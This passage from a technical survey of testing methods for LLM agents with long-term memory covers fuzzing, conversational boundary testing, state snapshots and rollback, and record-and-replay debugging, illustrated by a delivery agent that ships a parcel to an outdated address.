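| U-Fuzz, changing only questions | 33.0 | 57.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| U-Fuzz, changing only memory | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
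| U-Fuzz, both | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

The most informative comparison is with coverage-guided search, which is guided only by newly reached notes. On A-Mem, coverage-guided search retrieved 54% of the stored notes at least once and U-Fuzz retrieved 55%, yet U-Fuzz found more than twice as many failures. On Graphiti, U-Fuzz found twice as many failures although it reached slightly fewer notes (46% compared with 47%). Reaching the York note once shows that the system can find it, but not that it will find it after the customer rewords the question or mentions a sister. The results on LongMemEval, with 4,000 runs, were similar. U-Fuzz found 40.3 to 66.3 failures per system, and coverage-guided search 25.0 to 33.3.

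Changing questions worked better than changing memory on Mem0, A-Mem and MemOS, but worse on Graphiti, where an update can alter the links that later searches follow. Changing questions exposed failures quickly at first, then stopped exposing new ones. Changing memory took longer to prepare but kept exposing failures that changing questions couldn't.

Many commercial assistants don't reveal which notes they retrieve. To simulate this, Meng and colleagues hid the notes that Mem0 and Graphiti retrieved, and used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the questions. In this setting, U-Fuzz keeps a test if the answer differs enough in meaning from earlier answers. With 2,000 runs per configuration, it still found more failures than random changes or an unguided language model did, for both memory systems and both answering models. But without seeing the notes, a tester can't tell whether a wrong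 answer came from retrieving the wrong note or from misusing the right one.

After an update, U-Fuzz reports a failure whenever the old note ranks above the new one, even if the agent then answers correctly. Zep marks outdated links as invalid, so some of these rankings may be harmless. U-Fuzz takes its expected answers for unchanged questions from the benchmarks, so they include the errors in LoCoMo's answer key. The failure totals count distinct failures that a search found, not how often a user would encounter one, so they don't show that A-Mem is less reliable than Mem0.

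The validity check also limits what U-Fuzz can find. If the remark about the sister makes the system overwrite York with Leeds, U-Fuzz discards the test, because an unrelated change must not alter the note that the question depends on. It also discards the test if the system fails to record a move to York at all. This fits Meng and colleagues' aim of finding cases where the stored memory is correct and the agent misuses it. A tester who wants to catch the parcel bug in all its forms should save and inspect the discarded tests, since some will be storage failures.

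### Exploring through conversation alone

Sometimes a tester can see neither the memory store nor the agent's tool calls. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that only needs to start fresh sessions, send messages and read the replies. AgentEval targets points where the agent must check something before it proceeds, such as whether the customer has confirmed a cancellation.

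To discover what the agent does, AgentEval first has a language model pose as a customer in 12 sessions of up to six messages each, or 16 sessions of up to ten for a more complicated agent. The model asks what the agent can do, completes some ordinary tasks, repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it consistently, and then explores freely. Another model call gives each reply a label such as *request_confirmation*. A program then links two labels whenever one directly follows the other. Cho and colleagues built their automata in much the same way, but from recorded runs that included tool calls. For an airline agent, the resulting graph had 46 labels and 54 links.

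AgentEval tests a point in the graph by repeating the messages that lead there and then doing something unexpected, such as answering "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. A language model judges the result from the conversation alone.

Lin and colleagues tried this on four simulated customer-service agents from τ³-bench, a benchmark with airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks. The agents use tools and a database but have no long-term memory. With at most 50 such tests per agent, AgentEval covered between 38.8 and 46.0 distinct checks on average. It covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer checks when the test generator received only a summary of the graph, without specific points to target. Results varied by several checks between repetitions, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

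A language model with access to the agents' code and data attributed 81 test failures to the agents, and people confirmed 43 of them. The retail agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking for confirmation. The banking agent responded to wrong card details by giving the correct ones.

Some bugs can't be detected from the conversation alone. In tests that included the ordinary tasks, AgentEval detected on average 28 of 32 bugs deliberately inserted into the agents' instructions, but only 17 of 29 inserted into their tools. Agents sometimes worked out the right value from context despite a faulty tool, and a tool that silently changes a refund amount may leave no trace in the conversation. Similarly, if the delivery agent replies "Your parcel is on its way" after sending the parcel to Leeds, AgentEval can't detect the mistake.

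### From graphs to statements

Another weakness of AgentEval's graph is that one label, such as "processing an exchange", may cover several rules without describing how the agent should behave under any of them, so the test generator has to guess. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to AgentEval, replaces the labels with statements taken from the agent's own replies. For example, when the airline agent refuses a request, it may explain that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. AdaT² saves that rule and writes a test in which the customer asks to change only one of two flights to economy.

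It then varies the tests with a catalogue of 91 instructions, such as "omit one required input". For the retail agent, 126 statements and 91 instructions form 11,466 pairs, far more than the few hundred that AdaT² can try. It picks the statement whose wording is least similar to those it has already used, and then the instruction k with the highest score

f(k) = q(θₖ) · q(μₖ) · 0.5^mₖ

θₖ is the probability that the instruction makes sense for a statement, μₖ is the average reward of the resulting tests, and mₖ is the number of earlier attempts with this instruction. For both unknown quantities, q gives an optimistic estimate, so an instruction with few attempts still has a chance.

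AdaT² gives the highest reward to tests that the agent passes and none to tests that it fails, even though the tool looks for failures. Lin and colleagues chose this reward because a failed test may be invalid, and passed tests were more often valid in their data. Despite the reward, tests that used an instruction accounted for 10 of the 12 confirmed faults. Learning from earlier attempts added little. For the airline agent, AdaT² needed 52 attempts to write 50 tests, a version that never updated its estimates needed about 55, and random selection needed about 75.

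On the same four τ³-bench domains, between 62.7% and 83.3% of AdaT²'s tests were valid and had expected behaviour supported by the agent's instructions, tool code or knowledge base, compared with 47.7% to 68.1% of AgentEval's. When Lin and colleagues changed single rules in the agents' instructions, AdaT² detected all eight changes in the airline agent and four of eight in the retail agent. AgentEval detected five and two, respectively.

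AdaT² also ran more than three times as many tests as AgentEval. On the unmodified agents, an expert confirmed 12 faulty runs among AdaT²'s 1,176 tests and 6 among AgentEval's 350, or about one per 98 tests and one per 58. These counts of faulty runs are small, but they suggest that AdaT² finds more faults by writing more tests rather than by making each test more likely to expose one.

### What a fresh session leaves behind

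Both tools start every test in a fresh session, and Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that this restores the agent's initial state, including its database. This assumption is reasonable for the τ³-bench agents, but for an agent with persistent memory, a fresh session may clear only the context window.

If memory persists between tests, the tests interfere with one another. AgentEval can't look up customers in the database, so it reuses the customer IDs from its first conversations. One test might tell the delivery agent that a customer has moved to York, and a later test might pose as the same customer and expect the address to be in Leeds. The later test would pass on its own but fail as part of the suite.

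The graph would also become misleading. The delivery agent asks for an address in the first session, then skips the question in later sessions because it already has one. A graph that combines these sessions could join the start of a first session to the continuation of a later one, creating a route that no customer can follow.

Erasing the memory before each test removes this interference, but it also prevents the failures the tester is looking for. Each AgentEval test lasts at most ten messages and takes place in one session, so none could cover a user who gives an address in one session and requests a parcel in the next.

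The tester therefore needs two operations. The first ends the session but keeps the memory, like event 7 in the parcel example. The search should treat it as an ordinary action that can occur anywhere in a history. The second restores everything, including the memory, the orders database and the clock, and runs only between tests. If the agent saves notes in the background, the restore also has to wait for unfinished jobs or cancel them. Otherwise, a note from one test may appear during the next.

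A tester without access to the store can look for leaks by telling the agent an invented fact, restoring the agent to its earlier state and then asking about the fact. If the agent gives the correct answer, the restore was incomplete. Failure to answer doesn't prove that the restore was complete, because the note may still be in the store but outside the top k results retrieved.

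## Saving and restoring an agent's state

Suppose a tester suspects that the remark about the sister makes the delivery agent ship to Leeds. Comparing a run with the remark to a run without it is fairer if both continue from the same state, saved just before the remark. If each run instead starts from the first of the eight events, the model may store the York address in one run and miss it in the other, so a difference in destination may not be due to the remark.

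*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three operations for saving and restoring an agent's state. A *snapshot* saves the state at one moment. A *rollback* returns the agent to a snapshot and abandons everything that happened since. A *fork* starts a separate branch from a snapshot and leaves the original branch intact.

The tester can take a snapshot after event 5 and fork it into 60 copies. Thirty copies receive the remark about the sister and thirty don't, then all 60 go through the end of the session and the parcel request. If 12 parcels go to Leeds in the first group and none in the second, the remark is very probably the cause. U-Fuzz runs its original and changed tests on separate copies for the same reason.

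In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that any claim about which part of a history caused a failure needs an experiment of this kind. A finished transcript shows what came before the failure, but not whether the agent would have failed anyway. They cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in one repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt began with correct fixes for the earlier ones, and 36.5% when it began with what their own earlier attempts had left.

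### Copying a memory or building it again

A tester can reach the state after event 5 by restoring a copy or by resending the first five messages to an agent with empty memory. Rebuilding the state this way needs no access to the memory store, so it works even for a commercial assistant, but the model may store something different each time. If the model stores the York address 70% of the time, two rebuilt memories will differ on that point 42% of the time.

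One difference can lead to others. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes a memory update as

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

where x_t is the input, a_t the agent's action, o_t the feedback from the environment and r_t any reward. The new memory depends on the old one, M_t, and also on the action, which the agent chose partly from what it retrieved. If the York note is missing when the customer says that their sister still lives in Leeds, the model may see only a note about Leeds and decide that nothing has changed. The rebuilt memory then lacks two facts instead of one.

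Direct measurements of this effect are scarce. *MemCode* lists memory writing among the likely sources of its variation at temperature 0. *SubtleMemory* reports imperfect agreement between reruns on individual questions (κ between 0.83 and 0.91). These figures cover the whole process from storage to grading, so they don't measure how often the stored notes differed.

The order in which a system processes records can change the resulting memory even if no model chooses what to keep. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built memories twice from the same dated records, once in the benchmark's order and once in reverse. Their simplest memory system groups records that share words and keeps only the last one to arrive in each group. For all 63 questions in the main test, the two memories gave the answering model different records.

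Xu and colleagues then took 33 questions for which the reordering had removed exactly one supporting record. Accuracy was 87.5% with that record and 21.0% without it. Restoring the record raised accuracy to 88.1%, while adding an irrelevant record instead raised it to only 28.0%. They designed this system to expose the problem, and each user had only four to seven records. In A-Mem, by contrast, reversing the order changed tags and descriptions in the store but not the text that reached the answering model.

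A rebuild is unlikely to reverse the order of a whole history, but an agent that saves notes in the background may finish those saves in a different order. For the simple system, about 80% of possible orders changed which records survived.

A copy avoids these differences because it keeps one particular memory. The experiment in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) built memories once, at a temperature of 0.7, and then gave the same memories to three answering models. Runs from a copy can't show how often storage fails, so rebuilding suits tests of what the agent stores, and copying suits tests of everything it does afterwards.

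### What current systems save

The simplest approach is to save only the memory store. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds this to Agent Development Kit, Google's open-source agent framework, whose own rewind function covers a single session and leaves memory shared across sessions unchanged. ChronoMem saves the whole memory after every write and can restore any version by number. A user can also ask in words to undo a change, but on LoCoMo conversations the top-ranked version was the intended one for only 20.5% of these requests, so a tester should use the version number.

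Telling the model to ignore later messages is a poor substitute for restoring the memory. When Su and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score on LoCoMo questions was 2.3%, compared with 36.1% after a ChronoMem rollback. However, ChronoMem restores its local store first and then updates any separate search index on a "best-effort" basis. If that update fails, a search may still return a note that the rollback removed. ChronoMem also deletes later versions when it rolls back, and it can't fork.

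Agents also leave state in files and running programs, and a tester has to restore both together. If the tester restores only the files, a program may still hold the newer contents in its memory. The delivery agent could then have York in its notes file and Leeds in the cached copy.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent) that saves files and process memory together. To save files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top for later writes. To save a process, it creates a frozen duplicate that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. DeltaBox also writes a slower backup to disk. A rollback switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen duplicate.

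In recorded runs of an agent that repairs software, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, all of it while the agent was waiting for the language model anyway. Restoring a state took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen duplicate was gone and DeltaBox had to use the backup. Two other sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, took about 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore. Copying the files back and rerunning the earlier commands took 14.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent restarting the agent and repeating its actions. At that rate, preparing 60 repetitions of a test would take 14 minutes, compared with about a tenth of a second using DeltaBox.

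DeltaBox doesn't save the operating system's kernel, the separate process that handles network connections, or files outside the task's own directory. It also can't undo changes on a remote server. If the delivery agent keeps its notes in a file in that directory, a rollback restores them. If the notes are in a vector database on another machine, the rollback returns the agent to event 5 but doesn't restore the notes.

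Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, can undo some of these remote changes. Its snapshots save the sandbox's files and processes and record how many remote calls the agent has made. All later remote calls go through a proxy that records how to undo them. For example, before the agent changes a row in the orders database, the proxy saves the old values. A rollback reverses the changes, starting with the latest. On 50 recorded database tasks, saving a snapshot after every request and rolling back added 3% to the completion time.

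The prototype can undo only certain SQL database operations, and the proxy rejects any request it can't reverse. The prototype also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Forks are more limited than rollbacks because two branches sharing one orders database would interfere with each other. Planarian therefore blocks the new branch from using the remote service unless the service can create its own branches.

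Planarian also does not restore the agent's context window. This is deliberate, since an agent looking for a solution benefits from remembering what has already failed. A tester, however, has to restore the context separately, because if the delivery agent can still read about an earlier attempt that went to Leeds, the second attempt does not repeat the first.

Some effects cannot be undone by any such system. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) points out that the steps a rollback discards may include an email or a charge to a customer. The tester should therefore simulate the payment service as well as the courier, and save the state of both.

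### Copies that agreed with one another and were wrong

A list of saved parts doesn't prove that a restored agent will continue as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with their own snapshot code in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which an agent fills in missing slots of a grid by calling tools. The main test used a fixed program that had the right answers instead of a language model. After each snapshot, the program made the tool calls and repeated any that failed, up to ten attempts per slot.

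At first they switched off the environment's random tool failures. They restored each state five times and compared hashes, which are short values calculated from the saved data. The hashes matched for all 108 states. To test the comparison, they altered single fields in some saved states, and it detected all 45 alterations.

They then turned on the tool failures, at a rate of 0.05 or 0.20. They used 24 states, one for each combination of six task domains, two task sizes and two points in the run. Each state had its own random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random values a program draws, and the live run and restored copies of that state all used it. The table shows the number of states, out of 24, in which the runs differed.

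| Comparison | Tool-failure rate 0.05 | Tool-failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs from the beginning | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a restored copy with its random position | 0 | 0 |
| Final task scores, in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

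The cause was that the snapshot contained the grid and the transcript but not the position in the random sequence. Suppose the seed produces the sequence success, success, failure, success. The live run makes two calls before the snapshot, so its next call gets the third result and fails. A restored copy starts in a new process with the same seed, so its next call gets the first result and succeeds.

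Comparing the copies with one another couldn't reveal this, because all five started from the same wrong position, made the same calls and got the same results. Their hashes matched too, because the hashed data didn't include the position. Only a comparison with a separate reference, either the live run or a rebuilt state, exposed the difference. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position and restored it before each continuation, every difference disappeared.

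The shared seed did not help keep the copies in step with the live run. At the lower rate, 38% of states differed, and at the higher rate, 83% did, compared with about 45% and 84% expected from unrelated random sequences. Fewer states differ at the lower rate because many continuations contain no failed calls, wherever they start in the sequence.

Another reason the final task score didn't reveal the error is that the program repeated each failed call until it succeeded, so every run got the same grade. A language model might respond less predictably. If a memory search fails once, the delivery agent might try again, ask the customer, or ship to an address it saw earlier. The experiment doesn't show how often such differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

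Rebuilding worked perfectly here, but only because a recorded list of steps and a fixed seed determined everything. The restored copies had a large error under both seeding set-ups, though the exact counts depend on which one is used. With the benchmark's own fixed seed, the copies differed from the live run in 18 and 24 states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the version with one seed per state as the main result after seeing both.

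A snapshot can miss data cached in memory as well as random numbers. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, copying the database files back had no effect at first because the program kept using cached databases in memory. The program reported no error.

### A standard for claims about causes

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should report two things. The first is what happens when the agent continues from the same restored state with only that thing removed or changed. The second is a *replay certificate*, which measures how well a restored agent matches the original when the history is unchanged.

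The certificate can take two forms. If a claim depends on comparing individual runs, the restored run should match the live one step by step when both use the same random numbers. If it depends on rates, such as how often parcels go to Leeds, the rates from restored and live runs should agree within a margin chosen in advance. Hosted models may allow only the second form. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced the same output.

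A planned experiment would use a saved state only if it passes two tests. Five restored copies must have identical hashes and scores, and a restored run must match a separate live or rebuilt one. The experiment hasn't been run yet, so this standard is still a proposal. The second test is worth adopting now because it would have caught an error that the first missed in 20 of 24 states.

### Checking a snapshot of the delivery agent

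A tester can apply the same idea to the delivery agent before using a snapshot for anything else. The check below replaces the language model with a fixed script, so any difference must come from the saved state or the code around it.

1. After event 7, stop accepting messages and wait for background jobs to finish writing notes. Then save the entries, search index, orders database, context window and process state, together with the simulated date and the position of every random-number stream.
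2. Let the original agent continue under the script. The script searches for the customer's address, adds a note, searches again and makes ten calls to a simulated courier that fails at random. Log the result of every step.
3. Restore the snapshot in a new process with its own copy of the store, and make the comparisons in the table.
4. Run the same script on the restored copy and compare the two logs line by line, not just the final destinations.

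| Part | Comparison | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Export all notes, with IDs and dates, and compare them with the saved ones | The York note is missing or has a new date |
| Index | Run a fixed list of queries and compare the top k results in order | A search returns a note that is no longer in the store |
| Pending writes | Confirm that the queue is empty, wait a few minutes and export the notes again | A new note has appeared |
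| Clock | Read the date through the agent's own code | The address in Hull has expired |
| Random state | Compare which courier calls fail | The first failure comes at a different call |

The courier's failure rate affects how likely the last comparison is to reveal the error. If calls fail 5% of the time, two unrelated random sequences will give the same results for ten calls about 37% of the time, and the tester may miss the error. At a failure rate of 50%, the results will match about once in 1,000 times.

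The tester should also damage some restored copies on purpose, for instance by moving the clock forward a week, deleting one embedding while keeping its note, or restarting the random sequence. If a damaged copy passes the check, the check needs more queries or a longer script.

Once the script gives matching logs, the tester can bring back the language model. With a hosted model, the original agent can continue from event 7 only once, so a single live run can't provide a failure rate. The tester can instead use many different histories, continue each one both live and from a snapshot, and compare how often the live and restored runs fail.

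To compare two branches step by step, the tester should restore the random number generator's saved position in both. When estimating a failure rate, the tester should instead give each copy a new seed so that the runs are independent.

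## Replaying recorded runs

A snapshot preserves an agent's state, but a hosted language model can respond differently each time the agent resumes from it. Record and replay removes this variation by logging the results of unpredictable steps in one run and supplying them in a later run. If the delivery agent once sent a parcel to Leeds, a tester with a complete recording can make the agent's code repeat those steps a month later without calling the model.

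### Full replay and cut-point replay

Replay tools work at boundaries, the points where the agent's code calls something unpredictable, such as the model, a tool or the memory store. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output of every boundary call. The tool labels each call by name and occurrence number, so the third call to the model is agent[3].

In *full replay*, every boundary returns its recorded result. The run makes no model calls and repeats exactly, but it executes only the code between the boundaries, so it can test changes to little besides that code. In the delivery agent, that code might copy the city from the model's reply into the courier's form.

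In *cut-point replay*, the tester runs some boundaries live, possibly with new code, while the others return their recorded results. For example, a developer might add a check to the courier tool that blocks any parcel whose destination isn't the customer's latest address. The tester can then replay the model response that gave Leeds as the destination and run the new tool live against a simulated courier. If the tool blocks the parcel, the fix works for this incident.

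### Six incidents and 192 mutants

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents they constructed. Each involves a small agent that calls a model, then a tool, then the model again. The agents have no long-term memory, and simple programs with fixed responses stand in for the models. In one incident, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the tool treats the amount as 1,000 shares and sells stock worth about $190,000. The repaired tool has a limit that blocks the sale.

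The cut-point test for each incident replays the first model response and runs the tool and the second model call live. In all six cases, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on both the repaired tool and a harmless edit. A comparison test that replayed every boundary failed on all three versions because the tool never ran and the test always received the recorded unsafe result.

Because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, six successes out of six mainly show that the mechanism works. They also tried 192 mutants, which are copies of the repaired tools with one small deliberate change each, such as a different constant or > replaced by ≥. A test "kills" a mutant if its verdict on the mutant differs from its verdict on the unaltered repair. The cut-point tests killed 51 of the 192, and full replay killed none.

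No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 surviving mutants. Some of these changed code that the recorded input never reached. Others changed a check without changing its decision on that input, such as by replacing > with ≥ in a limit that the recorded amount far exceeds. The other 31 survivors changed details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. No surviving mutant let the recorded unsafe action through. The tests killed 62% of the 82 mutants that behaved differently on the recorded input.

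One recording can test only a small part of a tool, as the 110 mutants show. Replaying a recording of a customer who moved from Leeds to York won't run the code that handles a deleted address. The recording makes a good regression test for that incident, but the tester still needs generated histories to find other failures.

### Three cuts through the delivery agent

The most useful boundaries to separate at event 8, the parcel request, are the memory search and the model. Suppose the recorded search used k = 2 and returned two Leeds notes, leaving out the York note, which ranked third. A developer then raises k to 3. The tester restores the memory to its state just before event 8 and tries three cuts.

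| Cut | Result in this example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded retrieval, live model | The model still sees only the two Leeds notes | How a model or prompt handles exactly these notes | Whether the new search finds the York note |
| Live retrieval, recorded model | The search returns the York note, but the replayed response still asks for Leeds | Whether the new search returns the right notes | Whether a model would use them |
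| Both live | The model sees all three notes and ships to York in 18 of 20 runs | How often the combination works from this state | Whether the search or the model caused the other two failures |

Replaying recorded retrieval results works well for testing a change of model or prompt. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this "mock replay" and uses it to test a new model on past investigations of technical incidents. The new model receives the old tool outputs, and a report compares its observations, inferences and final verdict with the recorded ones. For the delivery agent, this method could show whether a new model still chooses an outdated address when the current one is also in its context. The test becomes unreliable if the new model searches for something else, because the recorded notes were retrieved for a different search.

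Live retrieval with a recorded model needs no text generation, so a tester can repeat thousands of old searches with little computation after changing k or rebuilding the index. The test should check the retrieved notes and ignore the destination, which is Leeds in every replay. Even a perfect search result doesn't show what the agent would do with it. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with several memory systems. According to a language-model judge, the agents did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant entries they received, depending on the memory system.

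This cut can also cause real actions by accident, since a replayed model response may contain a tool call. The September version of *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, replayed stored model responses but sent tool calls to the live environment. One replay tried to open a network connection to the host named in the recording. The October version also replays recorded results for tools connected through MCP, a common protocol. A tester who wants only the memory search to run live must therefore replay or simulate the courier as well.

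With both parts live, the test is an ordinary repeated run from a snapshot. Eighteen successes in 20 runs give a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 97% for the success rate. To investigate the two failures, the tester can save the notes retrieved in those runs and give each set to a live model 20 times. If the model usually ships to York when given the same notes, the failures probably came from variation in its output. If it nearly always ships to Leeds, the tester should check the notes for the cause.

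A tester can also switch from fixed to live responses partway through a conversation. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) did this with a driver-assistance agent in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. They scripted the model's first responses to steer the conversation through a vehicle check, then let a real model handle a request for winter tyres. The test checked that the agent booked an appointment with the right arguments. They warn that a test that replaces every interacting component reveals little about how those components work together. Their evidence for the method's benefits is qualitative.

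### Matching each call to its record

A log used to replay retrieval must contain the text that reached the model, which may differ from what the search returned. The code around the model may shorten a long note, or add memory to the request without saving it in the conversation history. MemUse, a tool by Xu and colleagues, therefore records each complete request as it is sent to the model. Without such a record, a tester could blame the model for ignoring a note it never received.

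During replay, the tool must also match each call to a recorded result. Chronicle gives the kth call to a boundary the kth result recorded under that boundary's name, and stops if the number of calls differs from the recording. This check misses some changes in the order of calls. Suppose the delivery agent originally searched for the customer's address and then for the sister's city, and new code reverses the two searches. Chronicle still returns the results in the old order, so the search for the customer's address gets the sister's city, Leeds. Chawla and Koul acknowledge the gap and suggest also checking the order of calls.

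*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends matching calls by their arguments and the state of the simulated session, so that two independent reads can safely occur in either order. Matching exact arguments works well for a customer number but is too strict for a free-text search. "Customer's current address" and "where the customer lives" would probably retrieve the same notes, but if the original run included only the first query, there is no recorded result for the second. The tester can stop the replay there or run the new query against a restored copy of the memory. Returning the notes for the most similar recorded query would risk hiding the difference under test.

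Recordings also contain personal data. Chronicle removes secrets before it saves a record, but a memory test may depend on private facts such as an address. Replacing every address with "redacted" would make an address in Leeds indistinguishable from one in York. A tester can instead replace each real address with a different invented one and use that replacement throughout the messages, notes and tool calls.

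### Repairing a failure or drawing again

When a developer changes an agent and a failed task then succeeds, the change may have repaired the fault, or the model may have happened to produce a better response this time. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a replay tool built to distinguish between these explanations. SymTrace replays a run up to a chosen step, applies a change there, and runs the remaining steps live. The replayed part matches the original only if four conditions hold.

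| Condition | How the delivery agent could break it |
|---|---|
| The task, starting state, code and settings stay fixed | The replay starts from a memory that already contains the York note |
| Given the same state and boundary results, the agent's own code always does the same thing | The code orders tied notes at random |
| The recording captures every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state | A background job saves notes in an order that nobody recorded |
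| The tool returns a recorded result only after checking the request's position and content, and separately verifies each replayed step | The tool accepts a changed query and returns the old notes |

Replaying a successful write returns the recorded response without changing the memory store. If event 4 wrote the York note and received "saved", a replay of event 4 also receives "saved", but the store still has no York note. A live search at event 8 then fails because the note is missing, though it was there in the original run. The tester has to restore the store's contents or run the recorded writes again on a clean copy.

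Luan and colleagues ran three multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents share the work, on 200 web tasks. The tasks tested tool use, not long-term memory. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and people marked the step where each failure began. Luan and colleagues then tried to reproduce each failure three times, either by rerunning the whole task or by replaying the steps before the marked one and continuing live. All runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature 0.

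Replay reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. The share of failures that recurred in all three attempts was 52.4% with replay and 41.4% with complete reruns. SymTrace reconstructed the recorded steps exactly every time, so the remaining differences had other sources, such as the live part of the run. In one case, a Wikipedia request that had originally succeeded was rate-limited after the replay. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit found an error rate of no more than about 7%.

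Replay helped more when it kept more of the run fixed. In the 71% of cases where it reused only two or three steps, reproduction improved by 9.8 percentage points. When it reused at least nine steps, reproduction improved by 25.7 points. Replay might therefore make it considerably easier to reproduce a memory failure that depends on several earlier sessions, provided the recording includes every write.

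Luan and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the failures. Rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired 6.9% of them. Asking the system to reflect on its earlier answer, or to consider a critic's advice, did no better. Their own method checks the run for symptoms such as repeated actions or unresolved errors, replays it to a suspicious step and gives the model a description of what seems to be wrong there. It repaired 20.1% of the failures in one attempt. Replaying to a random step and giving generic advice repaired only 3.7%, so replay alone doesn't explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much came from giving specific advice.

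Tasks that succeeded once can also fail when rerun. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. Even when a rerun passes, the original fault may remain. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. It never obtained the weather data in the original run. In a rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but stated that it had relied on general historical patterns.

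### Which step decided the outcome

Replay can also help locate the decision that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps all steps before a chosen one fixed, has the same model make that decision again, and runs the agent forward many times. This gives a failure rate for each step where the agent could decide again.

Suppose the delivery agent always stores York correctly at event 4. At event 6, the remark about the sister, it replaces York with Leeds in 30% of runs, and at event 8 it always uses the stored address. In the recorded run, it replaced York with Leeds. Replaying from event 5 with a new reply to the refund question lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Refunds have nothing to do with the parcel, but the rate falls because the agent also processes event 6 again. Replaying from event 6 also gives 30%, and replaying from event 8 leaves the rate at 100%.

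Shah's rule selects the latest step at which a new decision has a statistically clear effect on the outcome, which here is event 6. After event 6, the memory contains Leeds and the agent can no longer recover.

Some failures require two mistakes, such as keeping both addresses without dates at event 4 and then choosing the wrong one at event 8. For these cases, Shah estimates Shapley values, which divide responsibility among the steps by averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and newly drawn steps. In a simulated failure that required two of three steps to go wrong, those two steps had values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step had a value of about zero. The three values added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

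Shah validated both methods only on small synthetic models with known causes and did not cover real tools with side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that Shah does not report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, so the method's accuracy on a real memory agent is still unknown.

### How strict a replay check should be

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined what different replay checks accept. They took all 71 failures from an archive of 147 agent runs in AppWorld's simulated apps. They reran the agents' code, which GPT-4o had written in 2024, unchanged and with no model calls in fresh copies of the environment. The agents worked on single tasks and had no long-term memory.

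The study used two set-ups. The first followed the declared settings, including the random seed, and the second also reset the random-number generator to the same seed before every step. Each run had to pass the same check in two separate processes.

| What had to match the archive | Declared settings | Reseeding before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes, and verdict with test counts | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
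| Database changes, and verdict with test counts | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict with test counts | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The strictest check accepted 26 more runs with reseeding than without it. When Liu and Lu ignored printed output, the difference fell to four. One run never finished within the time limit under either set-up, so its final state is unknown.

Most of the original gap came from text about when login tokens expired. The declared settings failed the strictest check in 29 runs. In 25 of these, the first difference was in that text, and 24 of the 25 still ended with the correct database changes and verdict. In the other four runs, the output and verdict matched but the databases differed, for instance in stored password-reset codes.

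The looser check is reasonable for comparing the end states of fixed code. It is less suitable if a live model will continue from the replay, because the model may react to the changed text.

Even the strictest check can accept two replays that later behave differently. For one archived 65-step run, both set-ups reproduced the recorded output, database changes and verdict, and their database rows also matched. Liu and Lu then added the same call to each, requesting a password-reset code for an email address. Both calls returned the same success message but wrote different rows to the databases.

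The random-number generators were at different positions, and AppWorld draws a random number to make each reset code. When Liu and Lu gave both replays the same seed just before the call, the difference disappeared in both repetitions. The experiment shows that a replay can pass every check on past results and still diverge later, just as an incomplete snapshot can. It doesn't show that either replay would succeed more often, because either code could be valid.

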